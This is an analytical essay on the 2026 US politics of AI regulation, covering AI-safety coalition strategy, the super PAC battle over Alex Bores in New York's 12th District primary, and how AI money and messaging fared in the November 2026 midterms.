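People who want to keep AI safety separate from other causes often point to climate policy. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Republican John McCain and Democrat Barack Obama, supported a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits. In 2019 the Green New Deal, a Democratic resolution, combined emissions cuts with guaranteed jobs and health care. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and in July 2025 Republicans undid much of it in the same budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the ban on state AI laws. If AI safety becomes part of one party's programme, the other party may repeal it at the next opportunity.

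The order of events weakens the comparison. The parties were already far apart on climate by 2010, when the permit scheme failed in the Senate, so the Green New Deal can't have caused the split. Oil and coal companies had strong reasons to resist the bills regardless of what else was in them, and AI companies have similar reasons now. A second cause also isn't always partisan. Child safety and states' rights brought Republicans into the alliance against override, and a bill about catastrophic risk alone might have attracted fewer of them.

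Adding causes is riskier when they all come from one political side. Voters still divide less by party on AI than on most issues, but Republicans in the Demand Progress poll switched to supporting a block on state laws once the question described this as their party's plan. If an AI-risk group endorsed the labour left's whole programme, Republican leaders could easily describe the group as a partisan opponent. Working with unions on one bill and with conservative parents on another carries less of that risk, though each partner may resent the other.

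### Allies who share a slogan

People who say "let states regulate AI" want different things. Some want a strong national regulator and see state laws as a way to get one, while a governor may want no national regulator at all. Populists who want to protect jobs may try to stop companies from using even ordinary AI, which Leicht thinks would slow growth and hurt the workers it was meant to help. He also warns that politicians who put safety clauses in bills with no chance of passing might drop them once in power, when keeping the commitment would require them to give something up. On his view, AI-risk groups could help replace technology-friendly officials who understand the danger with officials who do not.

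Movements also attract spokesmen they cannot control. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to speak to the public. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk.

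Transformer's essay draws the opposite lesson from the attack. It argues that frightened people with no organisation to join are more likely to act alone, and that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show what would happen in a movement whose members believe they have only a few years left.

Allies can oppose the same clause without sharing a final aim, as they did in the July 2025 vote. Writing a law takes much more agreement, because every definition and exemption helps some allies more than others. Trahan's floor will test this soon. Child-safety groups and state officials could accept it and stop campaigning, while AI-risk groups would still have to persuade Congress to make the floor high enough to matter.

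## The 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote one of the state AI laws that an override would cancel, ran for Congress in 2026. The fight over those laws became part of the campaign, and rival AI groups spent more than $27 million on the race. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who had co-sponsored the same law.

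The 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan, including the rich neighbourhoods on both sides of Central Park. About two-thirds of its registered voters are Democrats, so the Democratic primary on 23 June in effect chose the new member. The seat was open because Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, was retiring. The other leading candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican who ran on a promise to impeach President Trump.

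### The RAISE Act and its author

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked as a data scientist at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. He says he quit over the company's work for immigration enforcement. He entered the State Assembly in 2023 and co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

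The act requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Newsday describes these as risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as AI causing a nuclear plant to melt down or engineering a new virus. They must also tell the state about dangerous incidents, but they do not have to hire outside auditors. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill considerably before signing it in December 2025.

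Leading the Future opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker one, but it still opposed Bores. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls being told by phone in November 2025 that an AI super PAC had made him its main target. According to his campaign, the network's founders had said publicly that they wanted to make an example of him.

In an interview with Rogelberg (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the attack as a signal to other politicians that the industry would go after anyone who led a push for AI regulation without its input. Bores was a good target for that purpose because he had led such a push and was now running for Congress, where he could write national law. Lasher had only co-sponsored the act, and the industry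 did not target him in the same way (WYSU, 2026).

### What the advertisements attacked

Leading the Future's advertisements mostly avoided the RAISE Act. One from Think Big, its Democratic arm, claimed Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Others attacked his years at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors. The network may have chosen these subjects because polls show that about four in five Democrats want more AI regulation, so an advertisement accusing Bores of regulating AI might have won him votes.

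Bores's rivals made a similar charge once Public First and its allies began supporting him. In a televised debate on 4 June, Lasher said that Bores was telling voters only "half the story", because he complained about the AI money against him but didn't mention the money from Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Schlossberg called him "in the pocket of big tech", according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. Three of the five commercials shown when the 4 June debate paused for a break were about Bores.

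Brad Carson of Public First responded to the claim that Anthropic controls his network by saying that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million. That reply is reasonable, but it takes longer to explain than the accusation. The network's help had a real drawback for Bores, because it let his opponents describe the author of an AI safety law as an AI company's candidate. Refusing to help would have hurt him too, because by early June his own campaign had raised about $3.7 million, less than half of what Leading the Future spent against him.

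### The spending figures

Published totals for the race differ because they date from different weeks and count different groups. Newsday put Leading the Future's spending at $7.6 million shortly before the vote, and the final figure was about $8.15 million. Estimates for Public First rose from about $12 million on the eve of the primary to about $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In November, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put that total at about $15 million.

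Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers spending by all the super PACs that supported Bores because of AI safety. The news digest AInauten reports that $19.26 million was spent supporting him and $8.15 million opposing him, a total of $27.41 million. If Public First spent $15 million, other groups must have spent about $4.3 million. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million, which would account for most of that. Teachers' unions and the Working Families Party helped fund another of the groups.

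These totals leave out the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to promote Lasher. That money and the spending on attacks against Bores total about $18.2 million. Outside groups spent slightly more to elect Bores, $19.3 million, or about $512 for each vote he received. A disadvantage in outside spending therefore does not explain his loss.

### Two candidates with the same AI policy

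Early returns gave Lasher about 39.1 per cent of the vote and Bores about 35.0 per cent. In a fuller count of 107,890 votes, Lasher had 38.9 per cent and Bores had 34.9 per cent, a lead of 4,303 votes for Lasher.

Both leading candidates supported AI regulation, so the vote could not show whether Democrats in the district wanted it. Lasher supports the RAISE Act and a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Bores had co-sponsored a state bill for a one-year moratorium. When a journalist asked, Bores could not name any policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. Before the vote, Carson called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said of his own network, "We win either way."

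In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He supported the RAISE Act, as did the candidate Leading the Future had helped defeat.

The race was closer to a test of salience, though a poor one. Bores made AI his main issue and Lasher did not, so a large group of voters who cared most about AI might have given Bores the seat. But Lasher told those voters that he would be the tougher regulator because no big AI company was backing him, so a voter who believed him could have put AI first and still chosen Lasher.

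### Did the attacks help Bores?

Many of Bores's supporters think the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash raised him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* suggested before the vote that his opponents might have turned an obscure candidate into a champion of AI regulation by attacking him first. In *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026), a Democratic strategist also describes Bores as little known before the network targeted him.

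The attacks clearly produced a backlash among donors. Larsen said he got involved as a direct result of threats to make examples of candidates, and Public First exists to counter Leading the Future. It is much harder to show a backlash among voters. Two polling firms surveyed the district both in late winter and in May, and their results allow a rough check:

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Other or undecided |
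|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 36% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 35% |
| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 32% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Primary result, 23 June | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% | 9% |

Bores and Lasher both rose a long way, although the AI industry did not target Lasher. In GQR's polls, Bores gained 15 points by May and Lasher gained 12. In Hart's, Bores gained 2 and Lasher gained 6. Lasher gained more than Bores between either firm's first poll and the result. The simplest explanation for much of Bores's rise is that undecided voters and Schlossberg's early supporters moved towards Bores and Lasher, who were both experienced state legislators.

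The timing also fits poorly with the backlash explanation. Leading the Future had been spending against Bores since December, yet a Schoen Cooperman Research poll still had him at 9 per cent in early February. Public First began spending in support of him that month, so any later gains could have come from its advertisements. However, the polls differ too much to date his rise precisely. At the end of February, Public Policy Polling had him at 20 per cent, while GQR had him at 11.

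A weaker version of the claim still holds despite these objections. The attacks brought Bores national news coverage and well-funded allies, and he needed both to stand out in a crowded field. In June, Izaguirre judged that the spending seemed to have helped Bores by letting him present himself as the candidate who wanted to regulate a technology that worries people. None of this shows that voters chose Bores because Leading the Future attacked him.

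### Did the deterrent work?

Leading the Future wanted to influence politicians elsewhere, and its advertisements could do that even if they changed no votes in Manhattan. A legislator considering a similar bill in another state can see that Bores faced about six months of attacks and lost. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election.

The network did not celebrate. Asked about the loss, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. That is possible, but the network may have had little to celebrate because the winner had co-sponsored the law it fought.

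Supporters of regulation say that the threat lost its force once Public First and its allies had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. In comments on Encode AI's website, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" because the race had shown the strength of the people who fund AI safety. Calvin said there that politicians no longer seem particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Both men have a reason to say this even if it is untrue, since a threat works only on people who believe it. Carson had also told NOTUS before the vote that a very narrow defeat would prove there was political support for AI regulation, so he was already prepared to interpret a loss favourably.

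Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, offers some independent evidence. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reports that he criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in the same week that Bores lost, and promised to keep working on AI. But he took up the issue before the New York result, and a deterrent matters most for people who have not yet taken it up.

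Bores wrote the act and became the network's main target, while Lasher put his name to it and attracted no such campaign. A cautious legislator could draw the narrower lesson that voting for an AI safety bill is safe but leading one is dangerous. Even that lesson would slow regulation, because someone has to write, negotiate and defend every bill. The next author also can't count on help on this scale. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he found it hard to see another battle like this one coming.

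### Endorsements and neighbourhoods

Local politics could explain the result without reference to AI. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and he had worked for all three. Voters who had liked Nadler for three decades could follow his endorsement when choosing a successor. Bores could not easily argue against that choice, and he told nyeditorialboard, in *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*, that Nadler had done "a fantastic job".

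Local loyalties also shaped the 2022 contest for the seat, after new maps joined most of the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side. Nadler, from the west, defeated Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the east. The 2026 contest resembled that one, since Lasher represented part of the west side in the Assembly and Bores part of the east. Peltz and Izaguirre (2026) note in *Jack Schlossberg, Kennedy scion and sardonic social media star, loses* that Maloney endorsed Bores.

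The results only partly fit this story. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, but he also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores was the local legislator and had Maloney's support. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Something else must explain his weakness on the east side, perhaps Bloomberg's money, Hochul's endorsement or the attacks themselves. Bores also had strong local endorsements, including those of the city's main teachers' union and its central labour council.

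The margin was so small that several explanations could be true at once. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 per cent of those who voted, had chosen him. Nadler's endorsement may well have moved that many people, as may Bloomberg's $10 million or Leading the Future's $8 million. The attacks could even have made Bores a serious candidate in the winter and then caused his defeat in June.

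### What donors valued and what voters heard

AI-risk donors supported Bores for reasons that had little to do with his district. Appeals to them stressed that he understood the technology and had used political capital on catastrophic risk when few voters cared about it. They also praised his work on preventing pandemics, which included a bill to screen orders for artificial genes. Few members of Congress have such a record. One appeal described a donation to Bores as extremely cost-effective and urged readers to give the legal maximum of $3,500. It also warned that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from AI regulation.

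Such arguments could persuade people anywhere in the country, and by February most contributions to Bores's campaign had come from outside New York City. Only 12 per cent had come from the district. Supporters also sought votes through personal contacts. One estimated that about 90 minutes spent messaging friends and acquaintances had gained Bores roughly 17 votes. If that is right, some 250 volunteers with equally good contacts could have closed the gap, though the estimate is probably too high.

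The appeals make more sense as an argument for electing a specialist than for gaining an extra vote in Congress. Lasher will presumably vote on most AI bills as Bores would have. Bores's donors were paying for the chance that he would write better laws and persuade colleagues to support them. Kovacevich thinks they also wanted to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. These may have been good reasons to donate, but they gave an ordinary Manhattan voter little reason to prefer Bores to Lasher.

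Bores's campaign relied on the everyday harms of AI, which had done best in the message experiments, even though many of his donors cared most about catastrophe, which had done worst. He told NOTUS that people would care about AI because it was affecting their lives, and gave the example of a child who becomes obsessed with a chatbot. In April he proposed an "AI dividend" to share the wealth that AI creates, and Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) connected the plan with voters' anxiety about losing their jobs.

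In his concession speech, Bores said, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," and blamed a few powerful people for deciding to make an example of the contest. AI regulation had been central to his advertisements and interviews, but the attacks may have pushed him to focus on it more than he had planned. In his election-night statement, he also said his opponents had discovered how ready people were to push back.

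Lasher campaigned instead on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics, and promised to make the party a stronger opposition to Trump. He won with 39 per cent of the vote without making AI his main issue, as one would expect if the district resembled the rest of the country, where voters rank AI well below the cost of living. His victory does not prove, however, that the district cared more about his issues than about AI.

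### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A good test of the backlash explanation would survey the same voters from before the first attack in December until June, recording which advertisements each person remembered and when their opinion of Bores changed. If he gained most among people who had seen the attacks but none of the advertisements supporting him, the backlash explanation would look much stronger. An open-ended question about the main reason for each person's vote would also show how many had AI in mind.

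An experiment would be better still. Campaigns send leaflets to particular addresses, so a super PAC could skip randomly chosen precincts and compare the results. Television advertisements don't allow this comparison because they reach the whole city at once. Neither network has much reason to publish a result showing that its donors wasted their money.

An analyst could easily test the local explanation with precinct returns. If endorsements and neighbourhood loyalties decided the race, Lasher should have done best where Nadler beat Maloney most heavily in 2022, even after adjusting for age and income. Where Lasher did better than Nadler's 2022 vote would predict, as he may have on the Upper East Side, the analyst could check whether residents had received more leaflets against Bores or more in favour of Lasher. However, precinct returns only give totals for each area, so they can't show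 whether the young people in Kips Bay were the ones who voted for Bores.

The result in Manhattan cannot show whether Leading the Future's $8 million worked as a deterrent, because the effect would appear in other legislatures. Researchers could compare how many legislators lead-sponsor AI safety bills in 2026 and 2027, especially those who plan to run for Congress. If those legislators stop being lead sponsors while co-sponsors remain plentiful, that would suggest the spending deterred them.

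## AI money and AI messages in the November 2026 elections

More than a third of the money that AI super PACs spent on candidates for Congress in 2026 went to the New York primary. The rest went to 67 other House and Senate seats. On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans supported by either AI network in close races lost.

### Adding up the money

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission when they pay for ads for or against a federal candidate, and the technology writer Molly White adds up these filings. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 seats as of election day, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans.

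This split makes the AI groups look more supportive of Democrats than they were. White's tally counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats, so all of the roughly $27 million that AI groups spent for and against Alex Bores in New York counts as helping Democrats. Without that contest, about $23 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

Most of the money was also spent early. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that White's count had reached $55.5 million by mid-August, 70 per cent of the election-day total. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that five days before the vote, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

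Other published totals differ from White's because they measure different things:

| Total | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, up to September |
| $79 million | White | All AI super PACs' spending for or against federal candidates, up to 3 November |
| Over $63 million | Public First | Its own spending in the election |
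| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two main networks' spending in primaries |
| $37.6 million | Citation Needed | Leading the Future's spending for or against federal candidates |

Public First's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If Leading the Future accounts for $37.6 million of White's total, all the other AI groups together spent about $41 million, so at least $22 million of Public First's $63 million must have gone to things White doesn't count. Some of it probably went to state elections, which federal filings leave out and which Jenkins describes groups on both sides spending on. Public First's parent nonprofit can also pay for advertisements about AI policy that don't ask anyone to vote for a candidate, and a network's own total may include polling and staff.

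Leading the Future's accounts have a similar gap. Its committees raised $80.8 million, spent $37.6 million on federal candidates and, according to Stan, ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That leaves about $23 million for everything else.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network may also have favored primaries and safe seats because it wants votes from both parties for a national rulebook, and helping one party take a seat from the other would make enemies. In July its spokesman told Axios that the aim was to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", which doesn't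 require winning close races in November.

### The Senate race in South Carolina

Among close general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Some of the money came through Building the Future, a committee that the network created late in the campaign to help candidates who favour data centres. The committee began advertising in mid-October. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

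White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the vote. Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed's tracker now shows $5.2 million. The total probably grew as late filings came in. White's figure includes money the network spent on Graham's primary runoff, which she won.

In South Carolina, a committee founded to promote data centres lost to a candidate who campaigned against them, but data centres may not explain the result. Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, and Democrats made gains of that size elsewhere with little or no AI money against them. In Kansas, AI groups spent only $81,000 on the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, who also lost. In Texas, White lists cryptocurrency money behind the losing Republican but none from AI groups. *RE* (2026),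 a memo from The Bench, which recruits Democratic candidates, reports that the party's Senate candidates ran 21 points ahead of the 2024 result in Kansas and 25.5 points ahead in Texas.

Graham lost despite $5 million in support, but we can't tell from the result alone whether any voters rejected her because of her association with data centres.

### How to read a win rate

After an election, super PACs often report the share of their candidates who won. In November, a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network and the model for Leading the Future, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent.

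White divided the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. The total, 84 wins in 92 races, differs slightly from the spokesman's count. White counted a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one side. For primaries, she looked at whether the polls were close.

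Fairshake spent $154.5 million and backed about one more winner than would be expected of a network with no influence. If such a network had given money to the same 74 favourites and picked sides at random in the 18 competitive races, it would have backed 83 winners out of 92 on average, a success rate of 90 per cent.

The dollar figures are less favorable, because the network spent small sums on safe seats and large sums on difficult races. About half of Fairshake's money backed losing candidates. Most of that went to the Ohio Senate race, where cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million trying to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, reported that the losses led lobbyists to question whether the industry had backed the right candidates.

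Winning 10 of 18 close races doesn't prove that the money was useless, however. If a network chose candidates who were slightly behind and more than half of them won, it may have achieved a great deal. To measure the money's effect, an analyst would have to know each candidate's chances without it.

Spending on safe seats can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't change who wins. White describes it as a way to buy or reward loyalty. A member of Congress from a safe seat has the same vote on federal override as any other member, and she may be grateful for the advertisements even if she would have won without them. The candidates' votes on the next override bill will be better evidence of this than their election results.

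### The two AI networks in close races

By July, nearly all the candidates backed by the two AI networks had won. CNBC counted 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

After November, Bloomberg counted 10 winners among Public First's 17 congressional candidates, or 59 per cent. The July and November records aren't comparable, because a candidate can win a primary and then lose the general election. Rhett Marques, for example, counted as a success for Public First in July but lost in Alabama's 2nd District in November.

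White's race-by-race results allow a partial version of the split she made for Fairshake. They cover these close contests in which either network spent money:

| Contest | Network | What it paid for | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | Leading the Future | Opposing Bores (D) | $8.2 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th (primary) | Public First | Supporting Bores (D) | About $15 million | Bores lost |
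| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Supporting Graham (R) | $5.2 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Supporting Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | Supporting Marques (R) in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | Opposing Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
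| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Supporting Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

In November, Public First got the result it wanted in two of its three contests, while Leading the Future got it in neither of its two. Over the whole year, however, about 59 per cent of what Leading the Future spent in these contests went towards results it wanted, compared with 5 per cent for Public First, because Public First spent so much of its budget on Bores.

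Neither comparison is strong enough to rank the networks. The November comparison covers only five races, and four other competitive races that had drawn cryptocurrency or AI money were still uncalled when White published. The table also leaves out some primaries, including the Illinois primary in which Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jackson.

Public First's best claim to have affected a result is in Colorado. The winner there, Manny Rutinel, had sponsored the state's 2024 AI Act, and the network spent $600,000 against the sitting Republican in the general election. Another super PAC, funded by Bores's supporter Chris Larsen and mainly concerned with AI regulation, had put $977,000 into Rutinel's primary. But $600,000 is a small sum in a contested House race, and sitting Republicans also lost that night in places where Public First spent nothing.

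### Advertisements that did not mention AI

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm recommended the congressional candidate Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, another advertisement promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

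These advertisements make sense if the aim is to elect a friendly legislator with whatever message works in the district. But voters who saw only these advertisements could not have known that AI policy was at stake, so the results can't show whether the electorate supported either network's programme.

Two other groups wanted voters to think about AI. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules, ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI and attacked both Democrats and Republicans. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who called AI the most important issue of the final weeks and connected it to jobs and living costs. El-Sayed, who wants a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, won his race. The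 other group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

### Advertisements about technology companies

Many candidates attacked technology companies in their own advertising. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for large technology companies, searched for such advertisements between 1 July and 30 October. It used a service that records closed captions from broadcast television and radio to find technology terms near the notice of who paid, and staff reviewed each match. It also searched Meta's and Google's public libraries of political advertisements.

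Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) lists 136 races with at least one such advertisement: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democratic campaigns used the message in 125 of them and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties used it in at least 17. It appeared in 86 per cent of the Senate races that Cook rated toss-ups and in all the toss-up races for governor.

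The true number is probably higher, as the group acknowledges, because the monitoring service misses some stations and all streaming television, and Google's library has no keyword search. But the report's title overstates what its method can show. The search terms it lists include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "AI" or "artificial intelligence". An advertisement about children's use of social media would count, so the 136 races are those with advertising about technology companies, and in some of them the advertisements may not have mentioned AI. The figure also doesn't measure how often each advertisement ran. The group repeats an estimate of $60 million for all this advertising, which is less than the AI super PACs spent.

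The two most common themes were living costs and corruption. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola told voters that technology companies' data centres were raising their bills. David Crowley, a Democrat who ran for governor of Wisconsin, promised to "make them pay". Other candidates linked their opponents to tax breaks for the industry or to technology executives' gifts to Trump, who used the industry's money to build a White House ballroom. Fewer campaigns talked about protecting children, pausing data-centre construction, AI systems that deny people health coverage, or the dangers of AI itself.

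In North Carolina's 1st District, one advertisement attacked Buckhout for having the support of AI super PACs. For a candidate in a close race, such an attack is a drawback to weigh against the $509,000 that Leading the Future spent on her, although nobody has measured how much it hurt her.

Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes candidates combining affordability, data centres and electricity rates in a single story. The candidates use technology companies to explain a problem voters already cared about. The Tech Oversight Project compares this approach with 2018, when House Democrats gained 41 seats after campaigning against health insurers.

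The Tech Oversight Project argues that the advertisements must work, because campaigns test a message before they spend heavily on it. The use of the message by so many campaigns is reasonable evidence that it tested well. But the 125 campaigns did not all decide independently, because campaigns copy one another and take advice from the same party committees. The tests also do not show which part of the message worked. An attack on a power company over the same electricity bill might have done equally well.

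### What voters said afterwards

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

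The 1 per cent figure fits earlier polls. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent of voters called AI the country's biggest issue and another 3 per cent put it second, while 46 per cent put the cost of living first or second. Months of advertising about technology companies evidently did not make AI a reason many people would give for their vote.

One per cent of voters can decide only a very close race. Suppose that 1 per cent voted on AI alone, that they would otherwise have split evenly, and that the issue led four-fifths of them to choose the Democrat. The Democrat's margin would grow by 0.6 points. That would not have changed the result in Kansas or Texas. It could matter in a race like Mississippi's Senate contest, where a few dozen votes separated the candidates the morning after the election (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep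 means for the tech world*).

Cygnal's question, like Gallup's about the most important problem, may miss some of AI's influence, since a voter angered by Peltola's advertisement might name the cost of living. People are also poor judges of their own reasons, and many name the issue that their party talks about most. The second question may overstate AI's influence, because respondents can pick an industry to crack down on without giving anything up. We also can't tell from their answers what kind of crackdown they want.

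The two answers are compatible, since many voters can support regulation without treating it as a priority. Members of a new Congress could regulate AI with public approval, but they could also neglect to do so with little fear of losing their seats.

Conversations with voters suggest that the unease is broad and hard to counter. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings. When told that the centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser with The Bench who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. He said they were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Younger union members in Michigan told him they feared for the careers they were just starting.

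### A Democratic wave

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in South Carolina, Texas and Kansas. They also won or led in 33 House districts and other contests where Trump had won by more than ten points, according to The Bench. Because Republican losses were so widespread, a Republican candidate's defeat is weak evidence of anything other than the party's unpopularity.

According to White's results, by the morning of 4 November news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had spent money, and the side with that money had lost nine. Democrats won all eleven races in which they had a candidate, so anyone who knew the candidates' parties could have predicted those results without knowing where the AI money had gone. In the twelfth race, in Nebraska, the Republican beat an independent.

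The losing Republicans had also taken money from groups with opposite aims, Marques from Public First and Buckhout from Leading the Future. A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

The wave also makes it harder to tell which races were competitive. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country was just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Many races rated as toss-ups therefore favoured the Democrat all along, and a super PAC that backed Republicans in them had worse odds than it knew. Yglesias applies the same caution to his own recommended candidates, most of whom were Democrats who won in a good year for their party.

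Some observers think the backlash against AI helped produce the wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, and In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* treats the losses as a defeat for the technology industry's spending. This could be partly right, since an unpopular government and an unpopular industry that supports it can make each other less popular. Local voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them, but Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, observed that Democrats and Republicans had hardly differed in those votes. If opposition to data centres was equally strong in both parties, it may have led few voters to switch parties.

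A researcher could use the Tech Oversight Project's list to match Democrats who attacked technology companies with Democrats in similar districts who did not, and compare how far each improved on the party's 2024 result. Comparing how many won would be misleading, because campaigns used the message most in the closest races. The researcher would also have to allow for local electricity prices, since candidates had more reason to blame data centres where bills had risen sharply.

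### Claims of victory

The results only partly support Public First's claim that they were "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Its rival lost the general-election race on which it spent the most, and the next Congress will be harder to persuade on federal override. But seven of Public First's 17 candidates also lost, and control of Congress changed because of a swing that extended far beyond the races where either network spent money. Public First can more fairly claim that Rutinel, who has written an AI law, will be able to vote on a national one.

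In July, Leading the Future measured its success by the number of allies it was gathering in both parties. By that standard it can still claim a good year, because most of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and a Democratic wave did not hurt them. Its threat to opponents looks weaker. White argues that the power of groups like Fairshake depends on legislators' fear of them, and that Brown's return to the Senate has given legislators less to fear. The argument applies less directly to Leading the Future, because it never spent close to what Fairshake did and its one expensive attack, on Bores, ended in his defeat.

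*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, separates AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the effect of the results on policy. The separation is useful because AI money and attacks on technology companies were prominent in the campaign, but few voters gave AI as the reason for their vote. The results will still affect AI law because they changed who writes it.

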